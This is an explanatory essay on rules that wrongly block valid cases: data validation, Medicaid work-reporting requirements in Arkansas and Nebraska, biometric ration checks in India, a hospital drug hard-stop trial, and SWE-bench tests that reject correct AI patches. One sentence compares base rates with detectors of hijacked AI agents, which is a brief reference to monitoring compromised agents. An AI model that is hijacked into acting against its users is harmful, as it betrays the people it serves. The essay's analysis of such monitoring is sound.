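The overall drop in false alarms is hard to estimate. Song and He reported false alarms in over 90% of columns with TFDV, over 20% with Deequ and about 4% with Auto-Validate, although the last figure excludes columns without a pattern. Shankar and colleagues count days rather than columns, and Glock and colleagues count records, so their results aren't directly comparable with Song and He's.

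### Contracts between teams

Teams can also agree on the rules in a data contract. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) describes three such contracts in a maritime project called OCEAN GUARD. They record the formats that the research and innovation teams can expect from each other and from sensors, web crawlers and outside applications.

Strict enforcement can keep bad data from causing harm. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) recounts how one wrong value, such as a negative figure for energy use, reached financial dashboards and delayed regulatory filings by weeks. The paper proposes contracts that nobody can bypass. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) has each step in a pipeline declare its columns and their types, so that a program can find mismatches early and check the actual data before saving any results.

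A data contract can prevent a rule from blocking valid records if the team producing the data says, before the rule takes effect, that some valid records look different. *AI-Driven Generation of Data Contracts in Modern Data Engineering Systems* (2025) proposes that AI write and update these contracts. This would save work, but it could also remove the conversation in which the team would have mentioned its exceptions.

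*A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) sets out a fuller process for data from factory equipment. Data stewards write a contract, others review it, and engineers test it on sample data before using it. The system then rejects messages that break the contract or sends them to a queue for repair, and alerts the stewards. The queue is safer for a new supplier than rejection, because someone can notice that the data is good and propose a change to the contract. The test will miss a contract that wrongly blocks the new supplier's data unless the sample includes data from that supplier.

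## Work reporting for Medicaid in Arkansas

Governments apply validity rules to people as well as to data. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and each state runs its own version. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to require some adults to work or do something similar to keep their coverage. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the rule the following spring. Most of them had probably met the requirement or qualified for an exemption, which would make their removals false blocks.

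### What people had to do and what they had to report

In 2018 the rule covered people aged 30 to 49. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each person needed 80 hours a month of work, job search, job training or community service. Pregnant women, people with disabilities, full-time students, carers and people in treatment for substance abuse could qualify for an exemption.

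State officials first searched existing data for evidence of a job or a disability, which spared two thirds of enrollees from reporting anything. The others had to file a report every month, and could do so only online until the state added a telephone option in December. Anyone who failed to complete the required hours or file the report in any three months of a year lost coverage.

People whom the data search missed therefore had to prove their work by filing a monthly report. If a shop assistant in this group worked 30 hours a week all summer but never filed a report, the state would remove that person from Medicaid, just as it would someone who hadn't worked at all.

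| Condition | What it tested |
|---|---|
| 80 hours of work or similar activity in a month | Whether the person worked, trained, volunteered or looked for a job |
| Pregnancy, disability, full-time study, caring or treatment | Whether the person had an accepted reason not to |
| Response to a letter or flier about the rule | Whether the post arrived and the person understood it |
| A new report every month | Whether the person kept up with a routine |
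| A report through a website | Whether the person had internet access and could use the site |

The state cared about whether people met the hours requirement or qualified for an exemption. Reporting this through a website was a convention, because people could have given the same information by phone or on a paper form.

### Measuring the loss of coverage

Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults by telephone in late 2018 and compared the answers with a survey from late 2016. They had 5,955 respondents in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The three comparison states are also poor and southern, and none had a work requirement in force.

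A simple comparison of Arkansas before and after the rule could confuse its effect with other changes in the state or the country. The researchers used a triple difference, which also draws on age groups that the rule didn't cover:

effect = (change for Arkansans aged 30–49 − change for other Arkansans) − (change for people aged 30–49 elsewhere − change for other ages elsewhere)

The table shows the share of each group with Medicaid or a subsidised marketplace plan. The survey counted the two types of coverage together because Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy marketplace plans for many people.

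| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

The formula gives (−6.8 − 3.9) − (1.4 + 1.3), or −13.4 points. After adjusting for differences in education, sex and other characteristics, Sommers and colleagues estimated a loss of 13.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 23.3). The share with no insurance rose by an estimated 7.1 points (0.5 to 13.6).

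About half of the 13-point loss is a drop in coverage measured directly in the survey. The rest depends on assuming that coverage in the target group would otherwise have grown in line with the comparison groups. Only 14% of the people contacted completed the survey, which is another reason for caution. But the state's own count supports the estimate. By December 2018 Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people from Medicaid, or about 12% of the low-income population aged 30 to 49, which the researchers put at 140,000.

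*The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), a later analysis of national survey data, found a smaller increase in the uninsured share, 4.4 percentage points. Among people below the poverty line, the increase was 7.4 points. The analysis found no effect on coverage among groups not subject to the rule. The size of the coverage loss is uncertain, but two separate sets of data show a loss.

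### How many of the removals were wrong

Before the rule began, nearly 97% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. In 2018, 3.9% of the group neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption.

If 3.9% of 140,000 people failed the work test, that is roughly 5,500 people. Even if the state removed all of them, at least 11,500 of the 17,000 removals were wrong by this estimate, and precision was no higher than 32%. Specificity could still have been as high as 91%. The gap between precision and specificity comes from the low base rate, as it did for the detectors of hijacked AI agents.

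The true precision may have been even lower. The 140,000 include many people who weren't on Medicaid and so couldn't lose it, and the state probably didn't catch everyone who failed the test. But the survey may have overstated compliance. Respondents described their own activities and might have exaggerated them. The published definition also counted anyone who was training, volunteering or looking for work, without stating a minimum number of hours. And someone with irregular shifts could work a lot on average but fall short in a particular month.

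These errors would have to be fairly large to reverse the result. For half the removals to be correct, more than 6% of the whole group would have had to fail the work test, and the state would have had to remove all of them. The survey can't be used to calculate the rule's sensitivity, because nobody counted the people who failed the test but kept their coverage.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

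Public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term *administrative burden* for three kinds of costs people bear when they deal with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme or rule exists and whether it applies. Compliance costs are the time and money people spend on forms, evidence and travel. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of lost control.

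In Arkansas, a third of people aged 30 to 49 with Medicaid or marketplace coverage had heard nothing about the work-reporting rule. In a wider group that included the uninsured, 44% were unsure whether it applied to them. People without a high-school diploma were less likely to know about the rule than those who had been to college, so it partly screened people by education.

Among respondents whom the state had told to report, only 49% did so regularly. The most common explanation from the others was that they believed they weren't meeting the requirement. All 22 people who gave this reason appeared to qualify, based on their other answers. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some false blocks would have happened even with a better website, because these people misunderstood the rule, wrongly concluded that they didn't meet it, and gave up.

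The website did make it harder to comply. Almost a third of those who weren't reporting regularly blamed a lack of internet access. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), by Sommers, Chen and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey in which only 11% of Arkansans preferred to report through a website on a computer. A smartphone was the most popular choice (33%), followed by a telephone call (28%). Letters could also fail to reach people. Of 110 people who had dropped out of coverage, 36% had changed their phone number or address in the past year, and fewer than half of those had told the Medicaid office.

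Neither survey measured psychological harm. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Pain But No Gain* describes the stress of knowing that coverage could end. This is plausible, but the centre campaigns against work requirements, and stress is hard to measure.

### What changed when the rule ended

In late 2019, after the court order, coverage in the target group had risen to 66.1%, and the difference from the comparison groups was no longer significant. Only 5.7% of Arkansans correctly answered that the requirement wasn't in effect, but people no longer had to know about the rule to stay enrolled. The recovery therefore fits the view that reporting had been the main obstacle.

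The follow-up compared 117 people who had lost coverage during the past year with 376 who had kept it. Of those who lost it, 56% had delayed care because of the cost, 64% had delayed taking medicine and 50% had serious problems with medical debt. All three rates were significantly higher than among people who kept their coverage. But Sommers and colleagues couldn't tell who had lost coverage because of the work rule, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't measure the harm the rule caused.

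### The case for the requirement

Supporters hoped the rule would move people into jobs, and that work would improve their health and lift them out of poverty. Sommers and colleagues cite research finding that work requirements in cash and food assistance produced modest, short-term gains in employment but didn't raise incomes. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that favours the policy, argues that a requirement for able-bodied adults could make Medicaid more affordable and direct it towards the most vulnerable patients.

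The Arkansas surveys found no gain in employment. The first estimated a change of −1.1 percentage points, and the national data gave −0.7. The first survey's confidence interval, from −8.7 to 6.5, is too wide to rule out a useful gain. But few people in the target group were failing the requirement, so the rule could move few people into work. The follow-up found 106 people in the state who neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption. Only 28% of them said they would like to start work if a job were available, and most of those who did wanted training or transport.

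State and federal officials responded to the first study by saying that the programme needed more time and that many of those who lost Medicaid might find private insurance. After 18 months there was still no sign of higher employment. This only partly answers their first point, because the court had stopped the rule after less than a year and a permanent rule might work differently. The evidence on private insurance is clearer. Of the 117 people who had lost coverage, 8% had insurance through an employer when surveyed, 26% had none, and 56% were back on Medicaid or had a marketplace plan.

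Some supporters also doubt that losing insurance damages health. Paragon Health Institute argues that randomised trials suggest no causal link between the two. Even if that's right, removing someone who qualified is still an error.

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the idea that the requirement was too cumbersome (ABC News, 2026). Eighty hours a month may well be reasonable, and most of the target group did that much or had an accepted reason not to. The Arkansas data show that reporting the hours was harder than completing them.

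### The federal requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, which extends work requirements to states that have expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults, including Arkansas. The requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, cover adults aged 19 to 64 unless they qualify for an exclusion. These adults can meet the requirement with 80 hours a month of work or community service, at least half-time study, or an income of at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage.

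A state that can't confirm that someone meets the work requirement must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reports the official estimate that 2.3 million people will lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million in 2028. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, expects between 4.9 and 10.1 million in 2028. None of these forecasts separates people who don't meet the requirement from those who meet it but don't prove it.

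Supporters expect Medicaid work requirements to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). Part of any saving could come from people who lose coverage even though they qualify. The government has also suggested that the requirements could bring 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty. *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* (Besser, 2026) cites a critique by two former directors of the office that produced this estimate, who said it rested on "completely unrealistic assumptions".

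### Nebraska's early start

States may begin before the deadline. Three planned to do so, according to KFF's *EER Survey Event Transcript* (2026), and Nebraska was the first to start, on 1 May 2026. The rule applies to about 70,000 adults there, and its designers avoided several of the obstacles in Arkansas.

Existing members in Nebraska need to show only one month of compliance since they enrolled or last renewed, according to the state health department's *New Medicaid Work Requirements Take Effect for Expansion Members Friday* (2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families opposes the work requirements but acknowledges in *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) that the state also accepts a person's own declaration as proof. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs that the state could use income and health records to confirm about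 74% of members without asking them for anything.

| | Arkansas, 2018 | Nebraska, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share confirmed from existing data | Two thirds | About 74% |
| How often the others must show compliance | Every month | At renewal, for at least one month |
| When existing members lose coverage | After three missed months in a year | At renewal |

Nebraska's first figures came out in September. In *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026), Joan Alker counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or whose applications failed. Of those who lost coverage at renewal, the state recorded 92% as "denied for failing to provide requested information". Another 4,434 applicants who couldn't enrol were listed under "any other reason", and it wasn't clear whether paperwork had stopped them too.

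Nebraska's health department calls the launch very successful. Its spokesperson told NPR that 86% of applicants subject to the rule either met it or were excluded from it, and that 93% of people already enrolled kept their coverage (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026).

These figures are compatible with the 92%, because one describes everyone the state checked and the other describes only those who lost coverage. Neither gives the number of false blocks, because people who lost coverage for procedural reasons didn't complete the process and may or may not have qualified. Nebraska's administrative records don't include an independent judgement of who qualified, such as the one a survey provided in Arkansas.

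Not every procedural loss is due to the new rule. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that 53% of people who lost Medicaid before the rule began had failed to complete the renewal process. Paperwork was therefore already a common reason for losing coverage, though the 53% isn't directly comparable with the 92%, which concerns the work requirement.

Gonshorowski planned to judge the process by the number of appeals. Appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but people who never received a letter, or who believe they don't qualify, are unlikely to appeal. The 22 Arkansans who misjudged their own cases probably would not have appealed.

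### Has data matching reduced wrongful refusals?

Matching almost certainly prevents some false blocks, because people can't lose coverage for failing to send a form the state never requests. Alker reports that of the 2,449 Nebraskans whose coverage was renewed because of a qualifying activity, 97% met the income threshold, which a state can often check in its own records.

But Arkansas already confirmed two thirds of its enrollees automatically and still removed thousands who qualified. Raising that share to 74% shrinks the group that must respond from about 33 in every 100 people to 26. If people in that group remained just as likely to lose coverage wrongly, wrongful removals would fall by only about a fifth. Nebraska's longer reporting interval and its acceptance of declarations could easily matter more. No study has yet separated these effects.

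The people whom matching misses may also be harder to reach. For example, someone who earns cash from several small jobs is less likely to appear in wage records than someone with a regular employer. More data sources would help with some of these cases. KFF found in a survey that fifteen states already use income data from food assistance for Medicaid enrolment or renewal.

Illness is harder to match than income. Nebraska looks for a serious diagnosis and signs of severity, such as a recent hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. Gonshorowski criticised other states' lists that exempt anyone with a diabetes code or a wrist splint, since many of those people can work. Nebraska's stricter test can miss a seriously ill patient who hasn't been in hospital.

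Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old man in Omaha, told NPR that he learned he had lost Medicaid shortly after doctors diagnosed his kidney cancer. He also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease. He said that a call-centre worker told him he hadn't met the work requirement, and that he cancelled a CT scan and other tests. His case illustrates the harm a false block can do before anyone corrects it, though not how often this happens.

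On 13 November 2026 CMS let states delay enforcing the Medicaid work requirement until July 2027. States that delay will still check who meets the requirement, but won't refuse or remove anyone for failing it. They could use those months to contact the people the rule would have removed and find out how many qualify. *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reports that by 20 November four states planned to delay, including California and Connecticut. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that the others have until 11 December to decide.

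## Two randomised trials of strict checks: food rations in India and drug orders in US hospitals

The Arkansas researchers had to compare states and age groups to estimate what would have happened without the work rule. In two other cases, a random draw determined who faced a strict check, which gives a more direct estimate. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, a fingerprint check on food rations didn't reduce theft, and it cut the rations of households that hadn't registered an identity number. In two Philadelphia hospitals, a computer alert stopped far more orders for a dangerous pair of drugs than the usual phone call did, but an ethics board ended the trial after four patients missed or waited for treatment they needed.

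### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain to about 800 million people. Each household has a ration card and collects its grain from a local dealer, who receives stock from the government. Some of the grain never reaches the households. For example, a dealer might give a family 20 kg, write down 25 kg and sell the rest privately. Economists call the missing grain leakage:

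leakage = value of grain the government sends − value of grain households receive

Jharkhand tried to reduce leakage with Aadhaar, the national identity system, which gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. A household member had to put a finger on a machine in the shop, and the machine checked the print against the Aadhaar database. For this to work, the ration card had to be linked to the Aadhaar number of at least one person in the household.

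In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this change with a large randomised experiment. Areas chosen at random got the biometric check early, while the others kept the old procedure for the time being as the control group. If officials had chosen the early areas, they might have started with those with the best phone signal, which would have made the check look better than it was.

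A 2020 working paper by Muralidharan and colleagues describes an experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries. The biometric check by itself didn't reduce leakage, and it slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting its grain. Households that hadn't registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less than similar households in the control group.

Missed blocks can be measured by the value of the grain that dealers diverted, and false blocks by the value of the grain that entitled households didn't get. The check didn't measurably reduce diversion, and unregistered households lost an average of a tenth of their usual ration. That average could mean that every such household lost a little or that one in ten lost everything.

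The fingerprint check didn't stop the theft because it confirmed only that a family member had come to the shop, not how much grain the dealer handed over. A dealer could still give 20 kg and record 25. The state also wasn't yet using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, so a dealer who sold some of it privately still received a full delivery the next month.

### When the state started using the records

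Later the state began to reconcile dealers' stocks, using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left and reducing its deliveries to them by that amount.

Suppose a dealer needs 10,000 kg a month and the machine records sales of 9,000 kg. The state assumes that the other 1,000 kg is still in the shop and sends only 9,000 kg. Nobody loses if the grain is there, but families are 1,000 kg short if the dealer has already sold it. The problem grows with time, and after ten such months the records show a full month's supply in a shop that may be empty.

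Leakage fell sharply after reconciliation began, but so did the grain that households received. A cut in deliveries has to come out of one or the other:

fall in grain sent = fall in leakage + fall in grain received

A finance ministry that looked only at the left-hand side would count the whole amount as a saving. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That would be 10% to 13% of the 15 million people in the experiment, but the two figures come from different versions of the paper and may not cover exactly the same population.

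The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than that on the fingerprint check, because it depends on comparing periods before and after the change, and a poor harvest or a new minister could also have affected deliveries. But the mechanism is easy to follow, and it suggests that the state could have avoided part of the loss by counting the grain in each shop on the first day and starting the records from there.

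### Whose circumstances did the check assume?

State officials designed the check for households with a linked number, readable fingerprints, a working network connection and a family member near the shop, none of which affects whether a household is entitled to food.

When India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar authentication for benefits in 2018, it recorded the government's position that nobody would lose a benefit because authentication failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with surveys in Jharkhand and Rajasthan, where between a tenth and a third of ration transactions failed authentication. The failures were concentrated among manual labourers with worn fingerprints, elderly people and people with disabilities.

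A household can still get its ration after a failed transaction if another finger or another family member passes the check. But IDR, an Indian publication on social issues, cites a 2020 survey in which more than 30% of people who had an authentication failure at a ration shop got no ration.

As a limited override, a dealer who couldn't take someone's fingerprints could send a one-time password to the mobile number on that person's Aadhaar record, according to Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights*. This helps a bricklayer with worn fingertips and a registered phone, but not someone who has no phone or a household whose ration card isn't linked to Aadhaar. Households with unlinked cards lost the most in the trial.

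An earlier trial suggests that biometric checks don't have to exclude people. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) evaluated biometric "Smartcards" for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, with a random rollout across 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. Payments became faster and less corrupt, and access didn't suffer. People without a Smartcard could still be paid in the old way. The two programmes also differed in other respects (one paid money and the other supplied grain), so this fallback may not explain the whole difference in results.

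### Ration checks in 2025 and 2026

A parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that 99.8% of ration cards had an Aadhaar number attached, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). Almost none of the households that were unlinked in the Jharkhand trial are therefore still on the rolls without a link, partly because some linked their cards and perhaps partly because others lost them. The committee still found poor network connections and fingerprint failures among elderly people and manual labourers, and asked for other ways to authenticate.

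One member could once authenticate for the whole family, so a household could send whoever had readable fingerprints. But in March 2025 the central government told the states to verify every person on every card by the end of April, in a process called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"). The government argued, reasonably, that checking one member couldn't establish whether the others on the card were real.

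Migrant workers have had particular trouble with this. A June 2024 order lets them complete e-KYC at any ration shop in the country, but a house painter from Jharkhand told IDR's writers that a dealer in Mumbai still sent him back to his home village to do it. The government also offers a face-recognition app, but it needs a smartphone, an internet connection and a phone number linked to Aadhaar. The writers campaign on food rights and chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

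The new process can also remove an override that used to work. Down To Earth describes a woman named Salvi who collected her grain with a one-time password until May, when e-KYC stopped her from doing so. Her son, a day labourer with three children, has been supporting her.

Many people are at risk. In Punjab, 2.07 million of 15.2 million beneficiaries (14%) hadn't completed e-KYC by December 2025, according to the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025). The department says states check flagged cases in the field before deleting anyone. If local officials do this, it should prevent many false blocks, because a visitor can see that a person exists even if the machine can't read their fingerprints.

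Officials across India removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025. The parliamentary committee credits the removals with improving targeting, and many of the cards surely belonged to people who had died, moved or registered twice. But the total counts correct and false removals together, so it can't be used to measure precision unless someone finds out how many of the cardholders were eligible.

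Jharkhand now also uses inactivity as a test. In June 2026 the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu reported that the state had identified 802,685 cardholders who hadn't collected rations for at least six months. By September it had suspended more than 400,000 cards, according to Vikram (2026) in the news outlet Prabhat Khabar. Jagran, another Hindi newspaper, reported that month that the rule makes cards unused for six months inactive from 1 October and gives their holders until 1 January 2027 to restore them by completing e-KYC.

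Long disuse of a ration card is decent evidence that the cardholder has died or no longer needs the grain. But the records can look the same for a builder working in Gujarat, or for someone whose fingerprints failed every month for half a year. Cardholders must complete e-KYC to get their cards back, so people wrongly stopped by biometric checks have to pass another one.

### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

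Hospital doctors in the United States usually order drugs through a computer, which warns them about wrong doses and dangerous combinations. It gives so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Doctors can't ignore a hard stop, so it ought to be more effective.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial of this idea that they and their colleagues had published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* the year before. For the trial, they chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine quoted Brian Strom calling the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The pair was therefore about as good a candidate for a strict rule as the team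 could have found.

The alert blocked the order when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together. Clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the override existed but was deliberately inconvenient.

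The team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. The software recorded which orders in the control group would have set off the alert. The team counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
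|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The alert cut the share of clinicians who reordered by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who saw it as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12, and odds ratios exaggerate changes in common outcomes.

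The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert. A pop-up appears at once, while a pharmacist has to notice the order, find the number and reach the doctor. Some clinicians in the control group may have cancelled the second drug after half an hour, which would still have counted as a failure. The alert's effect weakened after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end.

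### Four patients and an ethics board

The hospitals' ethics board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because the control group wouldn't get the alert. The board was so sure the alert would work that it was in effect calling the hospitals' usual care unethical, Strom told HealthExec in *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

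They found four cases in the alert group:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient didn't get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- One patient waited a day for warfarin.
- Another waited three days for warfarin.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The board still judged the cases serious enough to end the trial on 13 February 2007, about three and a half weeks early. Most of the data had already been collected, so this probably didn't change the main result much.

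The alert produced about 44 more desired responses per 100 alerts than the phone call, and about two delayed or missed treatments. That is roughly 21 extra desired responses for each patient whose treatment was delayed or missed. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the rate of delayed or missed treatment was higher when counted by patient, at about 8% (95% Wilson interval 3% to 18%).

There were twenty-one desired responses for each delay, but not every one prevented an injury, since most patients who take both drugs won't have a serious bleed. Nobody counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They also don't report how many patients in the control group had similar delays, so some of the four delays might have happened anyway.

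The main measure can count a false block as a success, because a doctor whose patient needed the antibiotic might see the alert, give up and not reorder within ten minutes. The researchers found such cases only because the ethics board had made them look at patients' records.

### The exception that was missing

The alert's wording helps explain who was wrongly stopped. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Doctors who wanted to add the antibiotic could claim that need by phone, but those who wanted to add warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic were told to discontinue the antibiotic first.

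The alert's text therefore had no exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin and couldn't stop the antibiotic. Two of the four patients waited for warfarin. Their doctors could have phoned the pharmacist, but the alert offered that option only for the antibiotic. The published accounts don't record what those doctors tried, so it is plausible but not certain that the missing exception contributed to the delays.

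Warfarin also accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group. Doctors often adjust its dose from day to day, so some of these reorders may have been attempts to continue an existing treatment. The quick exception for *Pneumocystis* was used for only seven alerts.

The people who wrote this rule worked at the university that ran the hospitals. They knew the patients, chose a well-established danger and provided an override, but still didn't foresee some legitimate orders. They were specialists in drug safety, however, while the people who received the alert were mostly residents in the middle of a shift, for whom making a phone call is harder than it sounds.

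After the trial, the hospitals went back to calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as when the patient had HIV. A true hard stop would have blocked the combination for all of them.

### Soft alerts and the habit of overriding

Most drug alerts are soft, and clinicians override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and warns that false alarms can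 lead clinicians to override alerts by reflex.

An overridden alert may still have been correct. The doctor may have accepted the risk and ordered extra blood tests, or clicked past the warning out of habit. But if staff override 98 alerts in 100, they probably aren't reading most of them, and will then miss real dangers that the software detects. Meta's engineers silenced their completeness alerts for much the same reason.

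One solution is to keep hard stops for a few serious errors. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of the total. The hospital hadn't assigned the alert levels at random, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of error each level covers. An intercepted prescription also isn't necessarily a bad one. In the Philadelphia trial, the prescriptions for the four patients who went without their drugs would have counted as interceptions.

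Drug alerts can also become less useful when they move to another hospital. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes a program that reviews prescriptions using written rules and machine learning. At the hospital used for internal validation, reviewers judged 86% of its 88 alerts clinically useful. At a second hospital, they judged only 26% of 310 alerts useful, although all but one were technically correct. At a third hospital, reviewers judged 66% of 117 alerts useful, and then six out of seven in a second test.

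The drop at the second hospital may partly reflect how reviewers scored the alerts. At the first hospital, reviewers called 76 alerts useful, but pharmacists intervened on only 12. At the second, both numbers were 82, so reviewers there may have used a stricter standard and counted an alert as useful only when someone acted on it. The program did better at the second hospital when measured by the share of alerts that led to action (26%, compared with 14% at the first).

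## Software tests that reject correct fixes: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Like the program that reviewed prescriptions at three hospitals, software tests can be used to check work that the people who wrote them never saw. Programmers write tests to check their own changes to a program. AI researchers have collected thousands of these tests and use them to grade code written by AI models, and audits in 2026 found that many of the tests reject correct code.

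### How the benchmarks grade a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI models) that draws on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of a program report bugs and ask for features there in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, or patch, usually with new tests. SWE-bench turns this material into a task:

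1. Researchers choose an issue that the program's maintainers have resolved, and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. The AI model receives the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes its own patch.
3. A grading program runs two groups of tests on the result. One group failed on the old code and passed after the maintainers' fix. The other passed both before and after, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.
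4. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

Before adding a task to a collection of this kind, researchers check that the old code fails the tests and the maintainers' fix passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this doesn't show whether every correct fix would pass. The check includes only one correct fix, which came with the tests, while an AI model's patch comes from outside the project.

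### A function name that the task never mentions

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a later, smaller version of the benchmark, starts from a user's complaint about pyreverse, a program in the Python tool Pylint that draws diagrams of code. The user says pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels for what kind of value a variable should hold, and wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

The maintainers' solution included a new function named `get_annotation`, and their test file first imports that function by name. If a model puts the same logic in a function named `read_type_hint`, Python stops with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. The grading program therefore rejects the fix without drawing any of the model's diagrams, which might be correct.

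The function's name is a convention that appears in neither the issue nor the old code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this task as its example of a test that is too narrow. It also describes tests that are too wide, which check for behaviour the task doesn't mention. In one case, the maintainers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs with one patch. The task describes only one of the bugs but the tests cover all three, so models often fix that bug and still fail.

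The maintainers' tests were reasonable for their original purpose. As Zhang and colleagues note, a test that demands the exact wording of a message is a fair way to protect a program from later accidental changes, but a poor way to judge a patch whose author never saw that wording. A human contributor to the project could have read the discussion or asked what name to use.

### What three reviews per task missed

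OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to solve this problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them found a serious fault.

One task the developers reviewed asks for a fix to a setting that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored. To pass, a patch must raise a warning that the setting will soon be removed, using the exact words the maintainers chose after a discussion the model can't see. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% for this or other faults, accepting that it would lose some good tasks, and chose 500 of the rest.

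AI companies then quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, so it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

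| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of unstated behaviour | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
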